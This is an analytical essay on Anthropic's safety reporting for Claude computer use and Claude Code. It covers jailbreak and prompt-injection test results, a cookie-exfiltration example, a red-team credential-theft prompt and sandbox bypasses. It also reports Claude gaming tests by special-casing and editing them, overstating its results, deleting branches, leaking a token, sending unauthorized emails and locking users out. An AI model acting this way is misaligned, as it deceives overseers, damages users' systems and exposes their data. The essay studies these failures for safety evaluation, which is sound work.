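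That report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. In many of the tests, Claude worked as an agent with a command line, a Python interpreter, commands for creating and editing files and, for the cyber tasks, a program for reverse-engineering software. The report lists no tool for taking screenshots or moving a mouse, so the institutes tested the model Anthropic was releasing but not its new way of operating a computer. Anthropic hadn't claimed that they tested computer use, but a reader who saw them mentioned in a post about it could easily have assumed they did.

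The safeguard results are still relevant to computer use. The UK institute gave Claude harmful tasks that required several steps with simulated tools. Claude complied with 12.9% of them when the testers asked directly, and with 84.4% when they used a simple template designed to get around its refusals. These tests covered misuse by the user, and the institutes reported no tests of instructions hidden in web pages or files. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release, but the addendum doesn't mention how easily testers got past the safeguards. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and they declined to judge whether the model was safe to release.

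### The argument for staying at ASL-2

Anthropic concluded that the upgraded model, with computer use, still needed only ASL-2 protections. Put together from the research post and the addendum, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for an AI system to apply skills it already has, and adds little skill of its own.
2. Anthropic's existing tests for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks would therefore still reveal a dangerous model.
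3. On those tests, the upgraded model showed no ability that called for ASL-3 protections.
4. ASL-2 therefore remained appropriate.

The claim about barriers and skills fits the evidence fairly well. The same model fixed 49.0% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark when working through text, but completed only 14.9% of the OSWorld tasks through a screen. Using a screen gave Claude access to more software, but it was a clumsy way to work.

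Lowering a barrier can still matter a lot. The RSP's weapons threshold concerned significant help to people with basic technical training, who are the people a barrier keeps out. A test of "existing" skill also depends on the tools that testers provide. When US AISI gave the model Python tools for questions about DNA and protein sequences, its score rose significantly, to slightly above that of human experts. The tools made no clear difference to questions about cloning. US AISI and UK AISI added that more tools, including some with graphical interfaces, would likely raise the biology scores. That was a forecast, and the questions concerned ordinary laboratory research, so it doesn't show that computer use made Claude more dangerous.

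**Weapons.** Anthropic argued that computer use was unlikely to add much to the most extreme risks unless the model also did well enough on tests of knowledge and skills. This is reasonable, because an assistant that can fill in order forms and run laboratory software is of little use to a weapons maker if its scientific instructions are wrong. But the argument depends on how far the model was from doing well enough, and outsiders can't judge that because Anthropic reported only that the model had improved on both kinds of test, without giving the scores.

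**Cyberattacks.** Anthropic thought attackers could already do most of this with existing tools. It conceded that computer use might let novices run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but thought that people who needed so much help would lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack. The institutes' results support this for the model of October 2024. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 90% of the UK institute's tasks for technical non-experts and 36% of those for people at apprentice level. Every model in the comparison failed three vulnerability tasks rated for practitioners or above. A novice who relied on Claude for the missing knowledge would have got stuck early. A stronger model could supply more of that knowledge, so this reasoning had to be checked again with each one. The institutes left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Control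 of a browser plausibly helps more with that than with breaking into a server from a command line.

Anthropic was using software engineering tests as an early sign of dangerous autonomy, and it argued that seeing and clicking was not essential to that kind of work. Programmers work mostly in text, and Claude's scores fit the argument. The argument is strong for AI that automates AI research, which was the concern behind the RSP's threshold, but weaker for a model that gathers money or accounts for its own purposes, since that model would often have to use web pages designed for people. Anthropic listed bulk account creation first among the misuse risks.

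At the end of the addendum, Anthropic wrote that the two new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in the RSP. Before the release, Anthropic tested the upgraded Sonnet's knowledge of weapons-related science, set it hacking challenges and had it solve software problems, but these tests were not the full assessment the RSP requires for a notably more capable model. Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged whether the models met that standard, for example by giving the growth in computing power or the time since its last full assessment. The published case that computer use posed no new catastrophic risk therefore consisted of a few paragraphs, which Anthropic described as "some of our preliminary reasoning".

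Anthropic also limited the conclusion to "this level of capability" and promised more research as the ability improved. With those limits, the conclusion was probably right, because a model that failed more than three-quarters of ordinary computer tasks, even with extra steps, was unlikely to turn a small danger into a catastrophic one. The conclusion didn't cover prompt injection, which was outside the RSP.

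### Whether it was better to release early

Anthropic also explained why it released computer use when it did. It expected future models to need ASL-3 or ASL-4 protections, and believed computer use might worsen those models' risks. It thought it was "likely better" to introduce the ability while its models needed only ASL-2, so that it could begin working on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

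The forecast soon came true when Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025. If Anthropic had held computer use back until then, the public would have first used it with a model that the company considered potentially much more dangerous. Some problems also appear only in public use. US AISI and UK AISI noted that their access had been brief and that users would likely find more thorough ways around the model's safeguards.

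The argument's weak point is that Anthropic used "stakes" to mean the risk of catastrophe. Someone whose private files leak suffers the same harm at any AI Safety Level. An agent's clumsiness doesn't protect that person very well either. Claude failed most OSWorld tasks because useful work often takes many correct steps in a row, but sending one file to the wrong address takes only a few. A low OSWorld score is therefore poor evidence that the risk from prompt injection is low.

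Anthropic's argument also compares releasing the ability in October 2024 with releasing it later, but not with running a smaller trial. The beta was open to developers through Anthropic's service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A trial with a few hundred invited developers would have revealed many of the same problems, though probably more slowly, and put fewer people at risk. Anthropic chose something closer to that for its browser extension ten months later. In its defense, the 2024 release was for developers, who had clear warnings in the documentation and could isolate the machine. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to move early, and advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask what Anthropic learned from the early release.

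According to its documentation, Anthropic had by 2025 added classifiers that checked screenshots for injected instructions. When the classifiers found a possible attack, they steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. Developers whose products ran without a person watching could ask Anthropic to switch this off. The documentation doesn't show whether Anthropic added the classifiers because of the beta or had planned them anyway.

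### How outsiders received it

Within days, security researchers demonstrated successful prompt injections. Willison added Johann Rehberger's demonstration to his launch-day post, and Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer described another in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024). These demonstrations showed that the attack could work, but measuring how often it worked would have required a systematic test. HiddenLayer sells software for detecting such attacks, so it had an interest in the result. Martin acknowledged that Anthropic "heavily warns users" to take precautions, and observed that these precautions limit the feature's usefulness.

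*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers 67 agents. The researchers filled in 33 fields for each agent using information that was public on 31 December 2024, and asked the developers for corrections. They found public information on a safety policy for 13 agents, on internal safety evaluations for five and on external ones for six. Most of the agents with formal, publicly reported safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic.

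The AI Agent Index has an entry for computer use, titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. It records that Anthropic had a safety policy, had published documentation and some demonstration code, and had concluded in the addendum that the model was at ASL-2. It lists the US and UK institutes and METR as outside testers, and notes that the published results came with no statement on whether the model was fit for release. It gives Anthropic's development costs as "Unknown".

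Casper and colleagues also put "Unknown" for the controls against harmful actions, although Anthropic had mentioned classifiers in the announcement, the research post and the addendum. The researchers may have missed these passages or found them too vague to record. Their figure for SWE-bench Verified, 53%, differs from the 49.0% in the addendum, perhaps because it came from a test with different software around the model. They warned that the index might contain mistakes, and only 36% of developers had replied to their requests for feedback.

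The index shows whether a developer published something better than it shows the quality of what was published. It has no separate field for prompt injection, so the lack of an attack success rate doesn't show up as a gap in Anthropic's entry. The researchers didn't score developers, partly because they worried that companies could game such an index with perfunctory disclosures. By the index's measures, Anthropic had disclosed more about computer use than most developers did about their agents, but most had disclosed little. The researchers could find no public safety policy for 54 of the 67 systems. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers only 30 systems, in more depth.

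## Computer use in the system cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward

In February 2025, four months after launching computer use, Anthropic published its first figures on how often prompt injections worked against the feature. They appeared in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a separate section on computer use based on automated tests and on red-teaming by Anthropic staff and outsiders. Anthropic also changed its definition of prompt injection from an attack by a malicious user to an attack from the agent's surroundings, such as a pop-up or hidden text.

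### The first measured rate

Anthropic built 176 tasks in settings such as coding, web browsing and email. Each task exposed the model to an injected instruction, and Anthropic recorded whether the model followed it. In one example, a user asks Claude to check a website and report what it recommends. The page lists steps, and Claude follows them until it has pasted the user's private cookie into the attacker's web page. With that cookie, the attacker may be able to get into the user's account without the password.

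Claude resisted 74% of the attacks without mitigations and 88% with them. On 176 tasks, that means the mitigations cut the number of successful attacks by slightly more than half, from about 46 to about 21.

Anthropic used two mitigations. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the behavior its developer wants, in this case ignoring the injected instruction. The second was a classifier that halted the model mid-task when it detected an injection. Anthropic reported only their combined effect and didn't explain whether the 74% came from the released model with the classifier off or from an earlier version without the training. The difference matters to developers who run the model without the classifier, because the training would still protect their users.

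The defenses had a false positive rate of 0.5%. Anthropic didn't define this rate, but it may mean that the classifier halts one harmless task in 200. In that case, if one task in 10,000 contained an attack, a million tasks would include 100 attacks and produce about 5,000 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught every attack, about 98% of the tasks it halted would be harmless, which is why a developer can't simply make such a classifier stricter.

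The 12% of attacks that still worked is a poor guide to the risk users would face. Anthropic made the attacks very challenging, and many of them did not yet exist outside its tests. On the other hand, the attacks came from a fixed set, while a real attacker can try something else after failing. Anthropic also gave no score for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that introduced computer use, so readers can't tell how exposed the feature's first users were.

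### A larger test with two familiar scores

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reported results from an expanded set of around 600 scenarios.

| Model | Attacks prevented without safeguards | Attacks prevented with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 88% |

Across 600 scenarios, the safeguards would have cut successful attacks from about 174 to 66 on Opus 4, and from about 186 to 84 on Sonnet 4. This time Anthropic gave no false positive rate for the safeguards.

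The scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the same as in February, although the test had more than tripled in size. Anthropic didn't explain this in the section on prompt injection, and the card's changelog lists no correction to the table. Anthropic more likely copied the old scores into the new table than retested the old model and got the same result. Even if the added scenarios were exactly as hard as the old ones, the chance of both scores coming out at the same whole percentages would be about one in ten, by a rough calculation.

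Anthropic did not add a footnote to say whether it retested the old model. If it didn't retest it, the comparison between the generations means little, because the models took different tests. If it did, both new models were slightly easier to fool than their predecessor when tested without safeguards, which a buyer would want to know.

### Counting refusals of harmful tasks

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card gave no computer-use figures for misuse by Claude's own users. Anthropic tested harmful requests written by people and others adapted from real abuse that its monitoring had found. It assessed whether Claude agreed and how quickly and reliably it worked. Claude was more willing to continue with malicious requests than it had been at the October launch, and it sometimes looked for a legitimate motive behind them.

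This was probably a side effect of Anthropic training the model to stop refusing questions that only sounded harmful. On one internal set of chat prompts, unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% to 12.5%, while answers that broke Anthropic's policies rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. Giving a user the benefit of the doubt in chat may produce a bad answer, but when Claude controls a computer, it may carry out the harmful task itself.

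Anthropic responded with further training, new wording in the instructions for computer use, and classifiers that summarize sessions and flag possible abuse. It could also warn users, remove their access to the feature or ban them. Three months later, in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic made nearly the same observation about Claude's willingness. It again gave no rate, although it reported scores for malicious coding requests in the same chapter.

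By February 2026, Anthropic was publishing refusal rates for computer use. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test of 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Anthropic ran each task once with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and once without it. Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of the time. For example, it refused to post fake customer testimonials on review sites, which is similar to the bulk posting Anthropic had worried about in 2024.

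Later models did not improve steadily on this. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported 84.68% for that model and 81.70% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported 85.71% for Mythos 5.1 and 93.75% for Claude Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 79.5% for Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, on its Transparency Hub.

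Comparing these scores across documents is risky. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 77.68% of the tasks in February's table and 58.9% in October's, although both tests had 112 tasks. The test or its grading probably changed. But Mythos 5.1 scored 87.5% in October, close to its September result, so the decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also reported that, in separate tests, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually easy to misuse when they worked through a graphical interface. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons. Anthropic had argued in October 2024 that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has. That may be true, but the models' refusals seem to have carried over to graphical interfaces less well than their skills did.

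### Rates by surface and by number of attempts

By the time of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had already replaced its single prompt injection score per model with several. In that card, it reported separate rates for each surface (the kind of environment the agent works in) and for each number of attempts the attacker had. For computer use, the attacker was Shade, a tool from the AI security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human help. Shade had either one attempt at each goal or 200. With 200, Anthropic counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt worked.

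With extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single Shade attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and with 200 attempts the attacks succeeded on 78.6% of goals. The safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

The two unprotected figures look odd together. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁷

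which is 100% for any practical purpose. Yet more than a fifth of the goals withstood all 200 attempts. The attempts were therefore not independent. Shade also learns from its failures, which should have pushed the total up, so some goals must have been far harder to achieve than others.

Anthropic reported 14 computer-use test cases in the Sonnet 5 card, and the Opus 4.6 figures fit that number, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. If three of the cases were impossible for Shade and it succeeded in about 23% of attempts at each of the other 11, its average success rate for a single attempt would be 17.8%, and after 200 attempts it would almost certainly have succeeded in all 11. The real pattern was surely less tidy, but an attacker's chances evidently depended more on the task than on the number of attempts.

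With only 14 cases, one more success or failure moves the 200-attempt rate by about seven percentage points. The safeguards made a difference of three cases. Without safeguards, attacks also succeeded against Opus 4.5, the previous model, in 11 of the 14 cases. The newer model improved mainly on the single-attempt rate, which fell from 28.0% to 17.8%.

Anthropic reasonably cautioned that real attacks would probably succeed less often, because Shade was optimized against Claude, the model could always find the injection and the scenarios were simple. But an attacker who puts an instruction on a public web page gets another chance with every agent that reads it, and so doesn't need 200 attempts against one person. The single-attempt rate may therefore be more useful for a site with many visitors.

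In coding, Shade failed every time against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. The computer-use test used a different attack, although VentureBeat described it as "that same attack" moved to a graphical interface. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached a 0% attack success rate on the earlier computer-use test. Switching to the new attacker raised the success rate of a single attempt on Opus 4.6 without extended thinking from 0.29% to 20.0%, an increase of about 70-fold with no change to the model.

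VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's disclosure with that of its competitors was better supported. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without breaking them down by surface or number of attempts, and Google had reported only relative improvements for Gemini 3. VentureBeat also noted that Anthropic had dropped its results for direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, and that this made comparisons between years harder. But the omission made the remaining figures easier to interpret.

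### Results against other attackers

The Sonnet 5 card shows why readers need both kinds of rate. Anthropic gave Shade 200 attempts at each of the 14 computer-use cases and reported the share of all attempts that worked, along with the number of cases in which at least one did. These are the results with extended thinking:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Cases lost, no safeguards | Cases lost, with safeguards |
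|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6.21% | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

For Sonnet 5, the safeguards cut the successful attempts from about 63 to 41 out of 2,800, but Shade still succeeded in four cases. The safeguards would help against an attacker who gets one try but do little against one who can keep trying. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Shade succeeded in more cases with the safeguards on. Anthropic didn't explain why. It may be chance, or Shade may have adapted to the safeguards and found different weaknesses.

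In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger thezvi found "some backsliding" on prompt injections and computer use. He guessed that Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training to avoid making the model dishonest.

The June results also show that whether coding is safer than computer use depends on the test. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 7.14% in computer use. In a week-long contest that Gray Swan ran with human attackers, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded least often in computer use, at 0.07%, compared with 0.1% in coding and 0.35% in tool use. Only three of the contest's 11 scenarios involved computer use, so this ranking is weak evidence.

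The same problem affects the 24.4% attack success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, in computer use. That figure comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes, using attacks that had worked against several different models. In a separate test with Shade, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 worked. The benchmark counts 15 attempts together, which explains some of the gap, but if each attempt had an independent one in 1,000 chance, at least one of the 15 would succeed only about 1.5% of the time.

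The likelier explanation is that the attacks differed. Gray Swan had trained this version of Shade against earlier Claude models, and Haiku 5.5 may resist its methods better than those models did, much as Opus 4.5 did with the first version. A developer deciding whether to let Haiku 5.5 operate a computer should plan for the 24.4% figure, because real attackers will use whichever attacks succeed.

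Haiku 5.5's overall rate on the benchmark was only 7.1%, and the larger models' rates were lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic later reported 1.0% for Opus 5.5. These figures combine coding, tool use and computer use, so a developer can't tell from them how safe any of these models is when using a computer.

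### Settings and permissions

A model card can show whether a new model resists the same attack better than the last one, and how a setting such as extended thinking affects the results. Extended thinking can have a large effect in either direction. For Sonnet 5 without safeguards, it reduced the share of successful attack attempts from 6.04% to 2.25%. For Sonnet 4.5, in the February 2026 card, it raised the single-attempt success rate from 19.0% to 41.8%.

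An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack does, which depends on which accounts are logged in and what Claude has permission to do. A stolen cookie counts as one success whether Claude is running on an empty virtual machine or on a computer where the user is logged in to a bank.

It is also hard to tell what "with safeguards" means for a particular product. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the classifier halts the model. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation, it makes Claude ask the user for confirmation. In the Opus 4.6 card, classifiers alert the model, which takes the warning into account. Anthropic wrote there that its safeguards were on by default in "many of" its agentic products, so it is unclear which ones lacked them. The value of a confirmation request depends on whether people read it before they click, which an automated attack test can't measure.

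Permissions matter even without an attacker. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model sent emails without authorization to finish a task. Better instructions reduced this sort of overreach in coding but not in graphical computer use, so a developer who wants to prevent it there would need to keep the model out of the mailbox or require approval before it sends anything. The developer would also have to test that approval step, because the system card can't show whether it works.

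Anthropic has sometimes included a product's behavior in these tests. For Fable 5.1, it ran its prompt injection tests with the fallback that customers would encounter, in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to Opus 4.8. This fallback could make the product easier to attack, because in June Shade's attacks had succeeded much more often against Opus 4.8 than against Mythos 5. Anthropic could test confirmation steps and website restrictions the same way in its own products. Other companies that build on computer use choose those settings themselves, and Anthropic couldn't test every combination.

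## Claude Code: from research preview to general release

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, so it decides what the tool may do without asking the user and can test the two together. But most of the test results it published in 2025 were for the model. Programmers had to learn about the tool's risks from its documentation and, from October 2025, from Anthropic's posts about where its protections had fallen short.

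### What can go wrong in a terminal

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, where it can access files, the command line and the network. A coding agent without that access would be of limited use, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a review of the company's agent security that the writer Heath Callahan dates to 25 May 2026.

An attacker can also exploit this access. Programmers often download other people's repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history. In its deployment guide, Anthropic warns that unusual instructions in a README, the file that introduces a project, may influence what Claude Code does.

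Claude can also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. Claude deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a server after misreading an instruction, tried to restructure a live database, and uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributed all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user hadn't intended. Such behavior is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

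The tool's operator can also misuse it, for instance to break into someone else's network.

### The launch post and the tests Claude altered

In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, describing it as an early product and saying it had finished tasks in a single pass that normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. The company promised more reliable tool calls, support for long-running commands and a better display. The launch post's "Building responsibly" section covers the model and doesn't mention Claude Code. It refers readers to the system card for the risk of prompt injection in computer use.

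The only reassurance about the tool itself was the promise to keep the user in the loop, which fairly described the default settings. Anthropic later explained that, at launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. The launch post didn't explain what a user should check before approving an action, or what might happen once they stopped checking.

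The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published the same day, mentions Claude Code once, in a short chapter on the model's "excessive focus on passing tests". Programmers write tests to check whether code gives the right results, and Claude sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem. If a programmer asked for a function that calculates postage and supplied tests for three parcels, Claude could write the three expected prices into the code. The function would pass every test but be useless for any other parcel. Anthropic calls this special-casing. Claude also sometimes edited the tests to agree with its faulty code. It mostly did these things after several real attempts had failed, for example because the tests contradicted one another.

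The behavior came from reinforcement learning. A model rewarded whenever the tests pass will learn ways to pass them, including some that don't involve correct code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's user testing missed the problem, which was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in records of the model's training. Anthropic added partial fixes before the launch.

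For programmers who still ran into it, Anthropic suggested telling Claude explicitly to write general solutions, and watching for three signs:

- many rounds of editing and testing on a single file
- comments in the code that mention particular tests
- unexpected changes to the test files

A longer example appears in the card's chapter on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic asked Claude to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Claude made it seven times faster, compared with four times for the human baseline, but its further changes broke some of the calculations. Claude then wrote code that recognized the test conditions and filled in the expected numbers. It reported that the finished program was "much faster", but by the timings in the card, the program took about 82 seconds per iteration, up from about 20 for the original.

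A permission prompt offers little protection here. The user sees a request to edit a file, approves it, and then sees all the tests pass. Reading Claude's reasoning may not help either. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave Claude multiple-choice questions with grading code that revealed the answer. When Claude changed its answer to match, its written reasoning scored 0.00 for acknowledging the code on both sets of questions. These weren't programming tasks, but the result suggests that programmers should inspect the changes themselves and trust Claude's account of them less.

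Anthropic disclosed this unflattering behavior on launch day and gave practical advice about it. However, it said only that special-casing happened "occasionally", so a team could not tell whether to expect it once a month or once a day.

Little in the rest of the card is relevant to the tool. The 176 prompt injection tasks included some in coding environments, but Anthropic gave no separate score for them. Anthropic also measured programming ability to check whether Claude might automate AI research. Claude solved 23% of 42 problems that each take a person more than an hour, well below Anthropic's 50% threshold. The card doesn't describe Claude Code's permission system or include any test for deleted files or leaked keys in ordinary work.

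### The misuse test of May 2025

When Claude Code reached general release three months later, it ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card for those models, Anthropic reported how they responded to malicious coding requests. It gave each model coding tools and tested it on 150 requests that its Usage Policy clearly prohibited, 50 borderline requests that were harmful, and 50 borderline requests that were harmless. The harmless requests tested whether the model refused too much.

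| Model | Safety score, no safeguards | Safety score, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% | Close to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | Close to 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | Not given |

Each score is an average over the three groups, so 88% is not the share of malicious requests that Opus 4 refused. If Anthropic weighted the groups equally, Opus 4 could have scored 88% while handling only 64% of the prohibited requests safely, provided it made no mistakes on the borderline ones. The real figure was probably higher, since borderline requests are harder to judge. But readers can't calculate the score for clearly prohibited requests, which matters most for misuse.

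"Close to 100%" is a good result if it holds up. The safeguards included further training and measures that steer the model or detect abuse after release, and Anthropic said it had checked that they didn't cause needless refusals. It didn't describe how far the test requests were worded to hide their purpose, as requests from people planning a crime often are.

The test used the same tools as Anthropic's tests of coding ability, which may differ from Claude Code's own. This difference matters less for misuse than for other risks, because an operator who wants the harm will approve every permission request anyway. The test didn't cover those other risks, such as hostile instructions in a repository, or Claude deleting the wrong folder or sending out a password while trying to help. The expanded prompt injection test in the same card included coding platforms, again without a separate score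 for them.

The card's chapter on reward hacking discusses special-casing again, with about five pages on Claude Code and how to word instructions. Anthropic also warned that Opus 4 was more willing than earlier models to act on its own. When testers gave it a command line, told it to "take initiative" and put it in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking people out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and it advised users to be careful with such instructions. Claude Code supplies a command line by default, but users controlled the wording of their instructions.

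### Criminals and state-backed hackers

Real cases of misuse followed within months. In a threat report in August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. In November it reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used the tool to spy on about 30 targets, a campaign it had detected in mid-September. The hackers told Claude they were carrying out defensive security tests, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

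The November case shows that a near-perfect score on the May test was little assurance against misuse. A model may refuse a request to break into a company but still carry out each step if it isn't shown the whole plan. Anthropic had written in the Claude 4 card that it would monitor for misuse and ban offenders, and it banned the accounts in both cases. Bans limit the damage but come too late to protect the first victims.

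Both reports could only be written after the misuse had happened. In them, Anthropic named Claude Code, described what people had done with it and admitted that the safeguards had failed, which makes the reports more informative about its misuse than the system cards of the same year.

### Who has to catch a bad command

The main document on everyday risks was the security page in Claude Code's documentation. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes a tool that starts with read-only access and asks before doing more. The page makes the user responsible for "reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval", recommends a virtual machine for work that involves outside websites, and states that no system is immune to every attack. It explains prompt injection and lists protections against it, but gives no attack success rates.

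In a later edit to the page, Anthropic corrected its description of where Claude Code can write. In the older version, from after October 2025, Anthropic told users that Claude Code could write only inside the folder where they had started it, unless they gave explicit permission, and called this "a clear security boundary". In the later version, Anthropic explains that the boundary is itself a permission prompt, and that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. A programmer who relied on the older version might have approved commands too readily.

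The two versions also differ on commands that download material from the web. The older one described a list of risky commands that the tool blocked by default. The later one explains that such commands need approval in manual mode, and that a rule blocking one matches only the command as written. It directs users to the sandbox for a limit that doesn't depend on the command's wording.

Users can also turn the prompts off with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a setting Anthropic called "unsafe in most situations". According to the security company Obsidian Security, Anthropic's documentation links the setting to data loss and system corruption and recommends using it only in an isolated container without network access.

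Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had created standing rules that allow commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. So a large share of users were no longer being kept in the loop as promised.

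### Sandboxing and its limits

Even people who kept the prompts soon paid them less attention. In its 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that approval fatigue appeared "within weeks" of launch, and that users approved about 93% of requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. But someone who has already approved two hundred requests that day will probably read the next one less closely.

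Anthropic discussed the problem publicly in October 2025, when it introduced a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the commands Claude runs. The sandbox limits which files a command can change and which websites and servers it can contact. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are needed. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could read a secret key and send it out, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox by altering the files that control it. Claude can work within these limits without asking for permission, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

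Sources give different dates for the post. A copy on Anthropic's product site is dated 8 October and contains unfinished edits, including a placeholder for a missing link. A third-party summary, *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), dates the published post 20 October. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) covered the release in November and quoted Anthropic's admission that giving Claude so much access creates risks, especially from prompt injection. That admission is more direct than anything about the tool in the launch post eight months earlier.

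Anthropic overstated the sandbox's protection when it wrote that a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". It was more careful in later documents. In the documentation, Anthropic tells users to review the sandbox's limitations before treating it as a hard control. In the May 2026 review, Anthropic explained that a program outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click could therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

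Network limits can fail too, as Anthropic found with Cowork, its agent for office work. The network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because Cowork needed to contact them. An outside researcher showed that, even with the filter working as intended, hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account through that connection. Anthropic fixed the flaw by checking whose account each request used.

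### Flaws that no model test would find

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic, which described three of them in its May 2026 review. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. In all three cases, it read and acted on settings stored in the project before asking. An attacker who controlled the repository could therefore run code on the user's computer before the user answered. Anthropic changed the tool so that it waits for the answer.

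No system card could have revealed these flaws, because they were in ordinary software that ran before Claude did anything. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have been just as exposed. The flaws are good evidence that a product needs some documentation of its own.

Anthropic published its review after the fixes, which is normal in computer security because an early announcement would help attackers. Anthropic also asks researchers, on its security page, not to disclose a flaw until it has had time to fix it. But the review groups the three cases without dating each one, so users can't tell from it how long they were at risk.

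The review also describes a February 2026 exercise in which a member of Anthropic's internal red team sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction for Claude to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

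That same month, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that no injected attack had succeeded in coding tests. Both results can be right, because the attacks reached Claude differently. In the card's test, the attack was in material that Claude read while working, and Claude could recognize that it didn't come from the user. In the exercise, the user entered the attack, so nothing marked it as suspicious, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped. Twenty-five runs of one prompt don't give a general rate, but they show that users can infer little about Claude's resistance to one kind of attack from its resistance to the other. They also weaken the case for leaving direct prompt injection out of the cards, as Anthropic did that February.

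### Auto mode and its error rates

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a setting in which a classifier, rather than a tired user, approves or blocks actions. The setting began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July.

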